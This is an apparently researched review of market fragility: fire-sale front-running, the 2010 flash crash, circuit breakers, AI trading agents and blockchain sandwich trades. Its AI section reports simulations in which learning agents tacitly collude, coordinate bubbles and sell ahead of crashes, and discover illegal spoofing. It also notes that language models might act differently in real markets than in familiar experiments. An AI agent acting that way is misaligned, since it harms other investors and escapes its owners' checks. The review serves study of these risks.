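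Bad news that reached all these managers is a less likely explanation for their trades because Barbon and colleagues compared clients of different brokers who traded the same stock on the same day. The results also held when they excluded stocks with recent bad news. They also studied a 2003 scandal in which New York's attorney general accused 27 fund families of illegal trading. Investors withdrew their money, which forced the funds to sell shares for reasons unrelated to the companies. After the scandal broke, other clients of the brokers handling these sales were 6.2 percentage points more likely to sell the same stock on the same day.

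Barbon and colleagues inferred the leaks from trades, because they did not observe conversations. But the brokers had a reason to leak, because clients who profited from a fire sale also paid them higher commissions. The victims would also have found the leaks hard to notice, because more than 60 per cent suffered predation only once, and those that suffered it more than twice went nearly three years between cases on average. Funds that rarely meet the same predator can't easily sustain the cooperation that Carlin and colleagues describe. Of the managers that held a fire sale, 40 per cent also preyed on another manager's fire sale at least once.

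### Resilience, distress and secrecy

Early selling by rivals helps a seller only if its price impact fades before the seller's own orders go through. For a fund that sells heavily for five days, an impact that takes twenty days to fade is almost as bad as a permanent one. So the fire sales may not contradict the theory that rivals help a seller when price impact is temporary, even though prices recovered completely.

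| Seller | Who could foresee the order | How fast prices recovered | Was the seller distressed? | What other traders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil fund | Anyone | Faster than on other days | No | More accounts supplied liquidity |
| VIX funds | Anyone who could do the calculation | By the next afternoon | No, but they had to trade daily | Probably supplied liquidity |
| Pension and balanced funds | Anyone, roughly | About two weeks | No | Unclear; hedge funds mostly took the other side |
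| Managers in fire sales | A few brokers and their clients | About twenty days | Probably | The best-informed clients sold alongside |

The Swedish orders that van Kervel and Menkveld studied fit the same pattern, although the institutions placing them were not necessarily in distress. Well-informed orders have a lasting effect on the price, so fast traders gain more by trading in the same direction than by taking the other side. Aquilina and Ysusi's British results are harder to classify because their data do not show whether the slower investors were distressed.

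The effects of distress and secrecy are hard to separate because the fire sales involved both. Barbon and colleagues also inferred the distress from the pattern of selling, and the average manager sold only about 9 per cent of its estimated portfolio. The 2003 scandal helps a little to separate the two, because everyone knew which fund families were losing money, but only their brokers knew which shares they were selling on a given day. Those brokers' clients still sold alongside them.

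Barbon and colleagues found less predation when a broker's best clients had to hold a fire sale than when less valuable clients did. They did not find significantly more buying, so brokers seem to have protected their best clients by keeping quiet about the sale rather than by finding buyers.

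## Do automated traders absorb fast crashes or deepen them?

The managers in those fire sales sold for at least five days, which gave other investors time to notice and respond. In a flash crash, prices plunge and recover within minutes. During the worst few seconds, the only possible buyers are programs that are already running, and most of the firms that own them avoid holding large positions.

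### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The SEC and the CFTC published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of the account behind each E-mini trade to compare that day with the three days before. Times in the table are New York time.

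| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares the company already owns |
| First few minutes | High-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs absorb the sales |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The price falls by more than 5 per cent, and high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they bought earlier |
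| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the drop |

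Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and exchange-traded funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. Some of the selling came from ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level.

The fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 2,700. If high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 5,400, even though nobody new wanted to buy. The official report concluded that the program did speed up as volume rose. Using volume this way assumes that a busier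 market can absorb more sales, but Schied and Zhang's model shows that fast traders can produce high volume without being willing to hold anything.

It is less clear how much this one seller was to blame. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that many reports had identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The firm replied that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the contract that day and that it hadn't meant to disrupt the market. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the program's orders set a lowest acceptable price. They argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest fund tracking the same index may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from absorbing sales in the other.

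### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded very often and held small positions. These accounts made up about a third of trading volume on the three days before the crash, but their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on those days or on the day of the crash. With the slower market makers included, it stayed below 6,000, or 8 per cent of what the fund company wanted to sell.

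As the price fell, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of this excess went to traders who hold positions longer than high-frequency firms do. Many were probably arbitrageurs who bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares at the same time, which passed the selling on to the stock market.

High-frequency traders also anticipated price moves, though only by about a second. On the days before the crash, they normally started 34 per cent of the sales at the best available buying price, but their share rose to 55 per cent just before that price dropped and fell to 15 per cent just after. They used up the last offers at the old price and then placed their own at the new one. They did much the same on 6 May.

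Kirilenko and colleagues estimated how these firms' holdings changed as prices moved from second to second, and found almost no difference between the price fall and normal trading. The slower market makers did change their behaviour, and according to the official report, fewer of them were active.

These results don't suggest that high-frequency traders started the crash, but they could still have made it worse without changing their behaviour. A firm that resells its purchases within seconds is useful when a longer-term buyer is about to arrive, but adds to the selling when none comes. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the price fell significantly further while these traders were selling their 2,000 contracts, but draw no conclusion about cause. Their data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so the data can't show how many offers to buy the high-frequency traders withdrew.

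The five-second pause came from an exchange safeguard that halted trading when a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded until an auction set a new price. This is close to the batch auction that deters predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, and the recovery fits that account. But bargain hunters might have arrived within a few seconds anyway, and a single crash can't rule that out.

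### One falling share or many

One afternoon is weak evidence of how high-frequency traders usually respond to sudden price moves. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018), reproduced in full in Sokolov's *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), examines 45,200 such moves in 40 large American shares traded on Nasdaq during 2008 and 2009. It separates 26 high-frequency firms from everyone else. For each share, Brogaard and colleagues removed the part of each ten-second return that they could predict from the wider market and earlier returns, then kept the largest 0.1 per cent of what was left. The average move was about half a per cent, 17 times the normal size.

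During a typical extreme price move, high-frequency firms traded 2,296 shares in the direction of the move and 2,539 against it, absorbing a net 243 shares from other traders. They absorbed more in larger moves, averaging 546 shares in the largest quarter of moves and 116 in the smallest quarter. In the ten seconds before a move, they tended to trade against its eventual direction, so they don't seem to have triggered it.

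These are averages, and high-frequency firms' response depended on how many stocks made extreme moves at once. When only one did, the firms absorbed 1,296 shares. When two or more did in the same ten seconds, the firms traded in the same direction as the move, by an average of 549 shares in each stock. They were roughly neutral when exactly two stocks moved and added to the pressure when three or more did. Of all the extreme moves, 57 per cent happened alongside another one.

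Brogaard and colleagues think risk limits explain the switch. They estimated how much the firms could lose in the next ten seconds on positions they had just built up. The estimate was $287 in an ordinary interval, $936 when one share made an extreme move, and more than $5,000 when more than ten did. These sums are tiny for 26 trading firms, partly because they cover only ten seconds of trading on one exchange. They show that risk grows as more shares move together, but not that any firm came near its limit. News affecting several companies could also explain the switch, because firms that react to it first would trade in the direction of the price whether or not they were short of capital.

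On days when a share made several extreme moves in the same direction, high-frequency firms usually absorbed the first four and then stopped. This does fit the risk explanation, because in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's terms, each move left the firms with less spare capacity.

A working paper by Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) challenges the more favourable part of these results. They studied price moves lasting a second and a half in 74 large, medium and small Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010. In the extreme moves, high-frequency traders made the crash significantly worse, while slower traders helped support prices. The results were ambiguous when they used a second method to identify crashes.

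Shorter windows could explain the disagreement, because a firm that sells in the first second and buys over the next nine looks like a buyer over the full ten, although Brogaard and colleagues saw no sign of this switch when they examined price moves second by second. The choice of shares may also matter, since their study left out small companies, whose shares have fewer buyers waiting. The finding that fast traders cushion isolated falls is therefore most reliable for large companies' shares and for price moves that take several seconds.

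### Market makers under contract

High-frequency firms on Nasdaq had no duty to keep trading, and neither did anyone in the E-mini. Some other exchanges have designated market makers, which promise to keep quoting prices in return for lower fees or other benefits.

On ordinary days, these agreements seem to work. In one week of July 2015, separate technical failures halted two American exchanges while the others stayed open. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, found that liquidity fell across the whole market when the failure removed designated market makers, but didn't change when it removed only voluntary ones. Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2017), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, found that firms on the New York Stock Exchange whose contracts set stricter requirements had more orders in the book and a smaller gap between buying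 and selling prices.

Neither study is about crashes. In *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025) identified 148 sharp falls in 37 large French shares in 2013. The average fall was 1.35 per cent over nine and a half minutes, much slower than the falls on Nasdaq. The Paris exchange's designated market makers were high-frequency traders, either specialist firms or investment banks.

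In the 121 falls that affected one share or a few, the banks' market makers bought throughout the decline. The specialist firms also bought, though the evidence for them is weaker. The other 27 falls happened on two days, when 13 or 14 shares dropped together. On those days the specialist firms sold in the middle of the fall and the banks sold towards the end, while slower traders bought at every stage. About a third of the average fall on those days later reversed, compared with about a quarter in the falls that affected fewer shares.

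So the contracts did not prevent the same switch that Brogaard and colleagues found among firms with no contract at all. The terms help to explain why:

- A market maker had to quote both a buying and a selling price for 95 per cent of the trading day. In a session of eight and a half hours, it could be absent for 25 minutes, which is longer than most of the falls.
- Its quotes could be far from the current price for most of that time. It had to match the best price in a given share for only 10 per cent of the time, averaged over a month.
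- It earned nothing extra for staying during a crash, and nothing in the contract stopped it from selling.

Two days are little evidence, and on one of them the French government had announced spending cuts after lowering its growth forecast. Market makers who sold that morning may have judged correctly that prices would stay lower. A duty to buy in those conditions would have made them take losses from bad news they did not cause, and an exchange would have to compensate them for those losses.

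### Selling before the halt

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a price move of a set size. Circuit breakers stopped Korea's market seven times in the summer of 2026. A halt is meant to give people time to find buyers and check the news, but the threshold is public, so traders can see a halt coming and act before it starts.

Investors with borrowed money have a strong reason to sell before a market closure. Suppose an investor puts up $100, borrows $400 and holds $500 of shares. While the market is open, the investor can sell a little at a time as the price falls. If the market closes for the day and reopens 20 per cent lower, the whole $100 is gone. An investor who expects a closure will therefore sell first, which pushes the price nearer to the threshold that triggers it and gives the next investor more reason to hurry. Other traders can sell ahead of all these investors,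 and they need only the closure rule and the current index level to do it.

Economists call this pull towards the threshold the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a model in which investors foresee the halt and respond sensibly. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers ran the model with and without a circuit breaker, so any difference in prices must come from the rule. In the model, as the market nears the threshold, volatility rises steeply, trading surges and large falls become more likely. In an earlier draft of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices and makes the market more likely to reach the trigger price than it would be without one.

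In China, from 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both thresholds that same day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do it at once. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news, and added to volatility. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so a rush to sell before a halt doesn't depend on automated agents, although programs could make it faster.

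Some markets also cap how far a single share may rise in a day, and buyers may rush in as the price nears the cap. An approaching market-wide halt can strengthen this pull. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their caps during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull was six times as strong when the index came within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt.

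The evidence from March 2020, when the pandemic hit share prices around the world, points the other way. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied nine halts in six countries. They found that in most of them, trading volume fell and the market became more stable as it neared the threshold. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report that their market data support their model.

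The design of the rules may explain part of the difference. The American rule pauses trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, and closes the market for the day at 20 per cent. American markets paused four times in March 2020 and never reached the second threshold. An investor who had not sold before a pause had to wait 15 minutes, whereas in China the wait could last until the next morning. The E-mini's five-second pause in 2010 gave investors even less reason to rush to sell, and its trigger depended on which orders were waiting, so traders couldn't easily predict it.

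In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, investors can predict the halt from the price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility rather than price, and its model suggests this would weaken the pull toward a halt. Trading would no longer stop at a fixed price that sellers could try to get ahead of, but their rush to sell could still bring the halt forward if it made prices more volatile.

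## What do AI agents do when they devise their own trades?

The crash studies mostly cover 2008 to 2013, when trading programs usually followed rules people had written. A learning agent finds its own strategy by trial and error, so its owner may not know whether it will buy during a forced sale or sell ahead of it. Researchers study such agents mainly in simulated markets, where they can see every trade and repeat an experiment with one thing changed.

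### How a trading agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that earned the most. For a trading agent, the reward is usually profit. Many of the experiments use a simple version called Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of every situation it can face and every order it can place. Each cell in the table holds a Q-value, an estimate of the profit that the order will bring in that situation, including later profits. After each trade, the agent updates one cell:

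new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) set α, the weight on the latest experience, at 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the trade earns 16, and the best estimate in the next situation is also 100. The new estimate is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (16 + 0.95 × 100), or 100.11. Each trade changes the table so little that the agent needs an enormous number of trades to learn.

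At first the agent chooses its orders almost entirely at random. Over time it experiments less and more often picks the order with the highest estimated profit. An agent that never experimented could keep repeating the first profitable order it found and miss better ones.

### Earning more by trading less

In Dou and colleagues' main experiment, two learning agents trade a new asset each period and know exactly what it is worth. They share the market with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and with a large group of investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders.

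A simplified example without noise traders shows what the agents can gain by holding back. The price starts at 100, the asset is worth 112, each share bought raises the price by 1, and everyone pays the final price.

| What the two agents do | Final price | Profit of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compete, buying 4 shares each | 108 | 16 |
| Hold back, buying 3 shares each | 106 | 18 |
| One buys 4.5 shares, the other buys 3 | 107.5 | 20.25 and 13.50 |

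Both agents earn more if both hold back, but each has an incentive not to. People usually need an agreement to keep holding back. The learning agents could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. Dou and colleagues ran the market 1,000 times, ending each run only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. With little noise trading, the agents earned about 10 per cent more than they would have by competing. That was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel.

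To find out how the agents kept holding back, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order that moved the price against them. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of an agent's usual trade did not change their behaviour. When the order was 2.5 per cent or more, both agents traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount whatever the order's size. They were still slightly more aggressive one period later, then returned to holding back. If one agent stops holding back, its trade moves the price in the same way and sets off a short period of competition, which makes the move less profitable. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the information the agents received, the extra profit disappeared.

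With a lot of noise trading, an agent can learn too little about the other agent from prices for this to work, but the agents still hold back. An agent that places a large buy order just as noise traders happen to be buying pays a high price and loses money. It then sharply lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and rarely tries one again, so it doesn't discover that it was unlucky. If a large order does well by luck, the agent repeats it and soon corrects its estimate. Bad luck therefore affects the agent's estimates for longer than good luck, and this discourages large orders most because their results depend most on luck. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence".

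Both mechanisms make the market less liquid and leave prices further from the asset's value. In the example, the asset is worth 112, but the price stops at 106 instead of 108. The price moves less, but only because the agents put less of their information into it. Adding agents weakens both mechanisms.

The agents' extra profit comes at other traders' expense, but whether to call their behavior "collusion" is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that colluding requires a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues say the agents did not have. Dou and colleagues also acknowledge that the second mechanism might not count as collusion under the definition in some earlier research.

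Agents that learned to hold back when trading ahead of a forced sale could hurt the seller. In the 100-share example with temporary price impact, a lone anticipator sold fewer shares early than competing anticipators did, and the seller received less. Several agents that had learned to act like a cartel would also sell less early, with the same result for the seller.

Market-making algorithms that learn can reach a similar result. Colliard reports in *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* that they stop experimenting too soon and settle on prices that seem profitable but aren't competitive. Investors then pay more to trade. An investor facing a margin call would be especially exposed, because they can't wait for a better price.

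### Building a bubble together

The agents in that study react to past results. A second study by Dou, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026, with Goldstein and Ji), gives agents a planning module that lets them anticipate how today's trades will change the situations they face later. The market also contains feedback traders and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs trade against mispricing but have limited capital.

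When good news arrives, the planning agents buy aggressively at the same time and push the price above the asset's value. Feedback traders follow the rise, and the agents sell to them before the price falls back. After bad news, the agents can do the reverse. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* notes that the simpler Q-learners did not behave this way. Goldstein's slides on the study (2026) describe the coordinated selling as a "crash-like reversal".

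The overshoot resembles the one in De Long and colleagues' model, where many small speculators can cause it without coordinating. Dou's speculators are few and large, and they trade ahead of purchases that their own buying has caused.

A simplified calculation shows why this depends on the strength of feedback trading. Suppose every share bought or sold moves the price by 1 and the effect is permanent. The agents buy B shares between them. In response, feedback traders buy g × B shares and arbitrageurs sell h × B. The agents then sell everything they bought. If each trade fills at the average of the prices before and after it, their profit is:

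profit = (g − h) × B²

If the agents buy 10 shares and g is one-third, they earn 33.3 without arbitrageurs. They earn 13.3 if h is 0.2 and lose 6.7 if it is 0.4. The agents profit from a bubble only if the feedback traders buy more than the arbitrageurs sell.

In Dou's simulations, the agents converge on this strategy "when feedback trading is strong". In the simplified calculation, feedback is strong enough once it exceeds the arbitrageurs' capacity to trade against it. A market could therefore become vulnerable because its arbitrageurs lose money, even if feedback traders are no more active than before. Zhao's loop-gain thresholds for Korean chip shares don't apply to Dou's agents, because Zhao's speculators are tiny and act independently.

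Dou identifies two reasons a joint bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. The first is that each agent has an incentive to sell early. Suppose the price has reached 120, well above the asset's value, and two agents hold 10 shares each. Feedback traders will buy 4 more shares in the next period, and each share still moves the price by 1.

| When the agents sell | First agent receives | Second agent receives |
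|---|---|---|
| Both wait until the feedback traders have bought | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| The first sells early, the second waits | 1,150 | 1,090 |
| Both sell early | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The two agents do better if both wait, but the first earns more by selling early, whatever the second does. A plan that suited both agents at the start may therefore break down once the bubble is large.

The second obstacle is that punishment is weak. If one agent refuses to join in the buying, no large bubble forms, so the others have little profit to take away from that agent. Dou's agents overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate form of the price triggers from the first study, again without communicating.

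Without feedback traders, an agent that buys and then sells the same number of shares earns nothing if price impact is permanent and proportional to order size. If impact isn't proportional, manipulation can be profitable even without feedback traders. Suppose each order moves the price by the square root of its size and fills at the average of the prices before and after it. An agent that buys four shares in four separate orders raises the price from 100 to 104 and pays 408 in total. Selling all four in one order lowers the price only to 102 and brings in 412.

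Real markets offer less opportunity for this, because the square-root formula that Maitrier and colleagues describe applies to a parent order as a whole. Four small purchases in a row move the price about as much as one large purchase of the same total size. An agent trained in a simulator that applied the formula to each small order separately could learn a manipulation that works only in the simulator.

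### How goals and experience shape an agent

A profit-seeking agent can also discover tactics that the law forbids. David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, tested this with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Byrd trained a simple profit-maximising agent in a simulated stock market, and it found by itself that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Byrd had already trained a second program to recognise spoofing, using a trader coded to spoof. When he used this program to reduce the agent's reward for behaviour that looked like spoofing, the agent stopped spoofing and remained profitable, although it earned less.

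A broker's learning agent could discover front-running in the same way. An agent that could see client orders, trade for the firm's account and keep experimenting would eventually try buying ahead of a client. If it were rewarded only for the firm's profit, it would learn to keep doing so. Byrd's remedy might work here too, since the broker's records show when the client's order arrived and when the firm traded. But the remedy can discourage only misconduct that the second program recognises.

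Even a goal that sounds harmless can lead to mispricing. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) describes a repeated game between a market maker, who controls liquidity, and another trader, who chooses how much to buy or sell. Each tries to maximise the value of its portfolio at market prices. The paper finds that under many simple learning rules, the pair end up keeping the price persistently above what the shares are worth. Both can gain from this because they already own shares. An owner of 100 shares is 100 richer on paper when the price rises by 1, even if selling them all would push it back down. Rewarding agents only for realised profits might remove this incentive.

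How a learning agent trades also depends on the market it trained in. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) compared agents trained with and without price bubbles. Agents that had never experienced a bubble followed short-term price trends and made later bubbles larger, while those that had experienced one traded on the asset's value, which tended to dampen bubbles. An agent trained only on calm years could therefore behave like a feedback trader in its first crisis.

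Zhu and colleagues' agents learned that bubbles were dangerous, while Dou's learned that they could create bubbles and profit from them. More experience therefore doesn't necessarily lead an agent to steady prices. The effect depends on whether the agent can influence the price and has feedback traders to sell to.

### Agents built on language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can trade without millions of practice rounds because they have already learned from vast amounts of text. They might have picked up human habits from that text, including following a crowd.

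Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested language models in versions of classic herding experiments, in which each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see how earlier traders acted. The models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had. But when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit, as most owners of a trading agent would, the models could be led to herd in situations where copying others was the best choice.

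Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, simulated a market in which every trader was a language-model agent. The agents tended to expect recent price changes to continue, as feedback traders do. Ouyang and Sui scored the agents' written reasoning for twenty patterns of behaviour, then changed the prompts to strengthen or weaken particular patterns, which significantly changed the size of price bubbles.

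These results are compatible, because an agent can give little weight to other people's trades and still expect a price trend to continue. If many agents expected trends to continue, they could become the feedback traders whom planning agents exploit. Owners could also change the strength of feedback overnight by changing their agents' prompts, even if the same traders still managed the same amount of money.

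The type of agent also affects how forced sales begin. When investors withdraw from a mutual fund, it may have to sell assets at poor prices, and those who stay bear part of the cost. Each investor therefore has a reason to leave if others are likely to. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) discusses an experiment that puts AI agents in this position and measures fragility by how many withdraw when economic conditions don't justify it. Q-learning agents coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund's assets could default. Language-model agents understood the structure of the problem better, but their beliefs about it differed, which made their combined behaviour harder to predict.

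A trader would find it easier to anticipate withdrawals by the Q-learning agents than by the language models. Disagreement among language models could protect a fund by spreading out withdrawals, but it also makes it harder for potential buyers to prepare.

Agents that manage household savings could sell together even if they picked different shares. Suppose a million accounts use agents with the same risk rule, which sells a fifth of an account's shares after the account loses 10 per cent of its value. If most of the accounts hold broad collections of shares, a 10 per cent fall in the whole market would trigger the rule in nearly all of them at once. Using AI models from several companies would vary the shares the agents pick but hardly change when they sell. Varying the risk rules, or requiring some owners to approve a sale, would change the timing directly.

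Using a variety of models would help more if the danger came from false news, because a mistake by one widely used model would otherwise affect every account that relied on it. Spreading the sales over time would reduce the immediate pressure but might give other traders longer to sell first, as in Zhao's simulations of split rebalancing.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Experiments on people always raise the question of external validity, or whether results from the laboratory hold in the real world. Goldstein considers this a much smaller problem with AI agents because "they do not know the difference between the two". A Q-learning agent acts only on the numbers in its table, so it can't behave differently because someone is watching. But a real market can still differ from the simulated one in ways that change what the agent learns.

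One difference is how the agents train. Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. If they traded once a millisecond for six and a half hours a day, this would take from less than one trading day to more than eight years. Firms can train agents faster in simulators, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do with agents that execute orders.

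But competing firms would not normally train their agents together. An agent that had never trained with a particular rival might not recognise the price moves that the rival treated as a breach. Avoiding large orders after bad luck doesn't depend on agents having trained together, so this behaviour seems more likely to carry over from separate simulators to a shared market.

More realistic simulations give mixed evidence on how capable the agents are. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) placed agents with a more advanced learning method in a market calibrated to produce realistic return patterns. The agents' behaviour broadly resembled the best possible strategy but fell short of it quantitatively. But Dou and colleagues still found collusive profits when they varied how quickly the agents learned and when they replaced the market maker with another learning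 agent.

The planning study also assumes that feedback traders keep trading after they lose. People might give up or run out of money. Leveraged funds fit this assumption better, because their mandates require them to keep rebalancing however much it costs their investors. I expect Dou's result to apply most directly in a market dominated by such funds, as SK Hynix's was in the summer of 2026, if a few learning agents are large enough to move the price.

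Goldstein's argument is weaker for language models. They read a description of their situation, and their training text probably includes accounts of well-known market experiments. A model might recognise the experiment and give the textbook answer, then act differently in a real market that doesn't resemble the textbook case.

As of late 2026, nobody has published a reliable count of the firms that let AI agents devise their own trades. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. In 2025, Dou and colleagues reported that leading hedge funds were increasingly adopting AI and that large digital platforms had begun to deploy trading bots based on reinforcement learning. They also mention that the SEC had approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. The order type only adjusts how long certain orders wait before they can trade, and doesn't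 decide what to buy or sell.

The public evidence therefore shows that learning programs are used in parts of the trading process, but not how often they choose the strategy. The Atlanta Fed's May 2026 panel discussion, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, said reliance on intelligent algorithms was increasing and asked whether common AI models could cause new forms of herding. Goldstein also asks, in slides from 2026, how markets might behave once AI trading algorithms arrive.

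## What happens on blockchains, where programs can see and overtake pending trades?

On some blockchains, a program that trades ahead can read other people's orders before they take effect, whereas on a stock exchange it has to guess what they are about to do. A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers share and keep in agreement, adding new ones in batches called blocks. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs smart contracts, which are programs that can hold and move money.

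Trades on Ethereum ordinarily go to a public queue, the mempool, where they wait for a place in a block. When Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues studied the network in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), a new block appeared about every 15 seconds. During the wait, anyone could see what each trader was buying and how much.

Each transaction offers a fee, and block producers normally put the transactions with the highest fees first. A bot that sees a large purchase can copy it, offer a higher fee and buy first. Other bots see the same opportunity, so they bid against each other. In one contest that Daian and colleagues recorded, a bot responded to a rival's higher bid within 55 milliseconds.

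Block producers can also profit by choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Daian and colleagues called the profit available from this "miner extractable value", after the miners who then produced Ethereum's blocks. It is now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV. Daian and colleagues warned that if an old block contained enough MEV, miners might rewrite the blockchain's recent history to take it.

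MEV includes more than trading ahead. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of $541 million in MEV on Ethereum over 32 months, mainly from sandwich trades, loan liquidations and arbitrage between exchanges.

### Sandwich trades

On many blockchain exchanges, traders deal with a pool instead of an order book. The pool is a smart contract that holds two assets and sets the price by formula. In a constant-product pool, each trade must leave the product of the two assets' quantities unchanged, ignoring fees.

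Suppose a small pool holds 1,000 tokens and $90,000, so the product is 90 million. A trader wants 100 tokens. That would leave 900 in the pool, which must then hold $100,000, so the trader should pay $10,000. A bot sees the order and places one trade on each side of it:

| Step | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 90,000 | – |
| Bot buys 100 tokens | 900 | 100,000 | Bot pays $10,000 |
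| Trader buys 100 tokens | 800 | 112,500 | Trader pays $12,500 |
| Bot sells 100 tokens | 900 | 100,000 | Bot receives $12,500 |

The bot makes the $2,500 that the trader overpays. The pool ends up in the same state as it would have without the bot, but the price of the next token peaks at about $141 before falling back to $111. A front-running broker causes the same overshoot by holding its shares until the client's order is complete.

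Traders can limit the damage by setting the worst price they will accept. If this trader refused to pay more than $11,000, the bot could buy only about 44 tokens first and would earn about $1,000. But a tight limit makes the trade more likely to fail when the price moves for other reasons.

On Hyperliquid, traders who announced their orders paid less than those who didn't. Orders in Ethereum's public queue are also announced, but other sellers have only seconds to respond, and anyone who pays enough can trade ahead of a pending order.

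The most recent count, in *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), covers sandwich trades between July 2023 and June 2026. It found 1.79 million against public orders on Ethereum and 28 million on Solana, a rival blockchain. The Solana sandwiches earned the bots $345 million after fees, or about $12 each. The count includes only bots for which at least a quarter of trades belonged to sandwiches. Raising that threshold to half cuts the Solana count to 18 million and the Ethereum count to 0.57 million.

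### Bots that liquidate loans

Lending platforms such as Aave and Compound lend to anonymous borrowers, so they require collateral worth more than the loan. A smart contract checks each loan with a formula:

health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

A loan of $110 backed by $150 of collateral with a threshold of 80 per cent has a health factor of 1.09. If the collateral loses just over 8 per cent of its value, the factor falls below 1. Anyone may then repay some or all of the loan and take collateral at a discount. The discount rewards bots for repaying loans before the collateral is worth less than the debt, which protects the lenders.

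Lehar and Parlour (2022), in *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets*, describe one such liquidation. A bot repaid 39,330 digital dollars of a borrower's debt and received 22.80 ether, Ethereum's currency. It sold 21.50 ether to recover the 39,330 dollars and paid 0.85 in fees, which left it 0.45 ether, or about $879. The bot liquidated 42 other loans that day.

The bot's sale lowers the price of the collateral. Lending platforms take their prices from exchanges, so the lower price can push other loans below their thresholds. *Mitigating Decentralized Finance Liquidations with Reversible Call Options* (2023) describes a case in which a liquidator's sale cut the price of ether on one exchange by 6.95 per cent.

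Lehar and Parlour studied 42,324 liquidations on Aave and Compound between 2018 and 2022, worth about $2.5 billion. The sales lowered prices on the exchange where they took place and then on others, and part of the fall was permanent. They argue that the sales reveal no new information, because the rule that triggers them uses only public information. But liquidations come in waves when prices are already falling, so some of the lasting decline may reflect the bad news that first pushed prices down.

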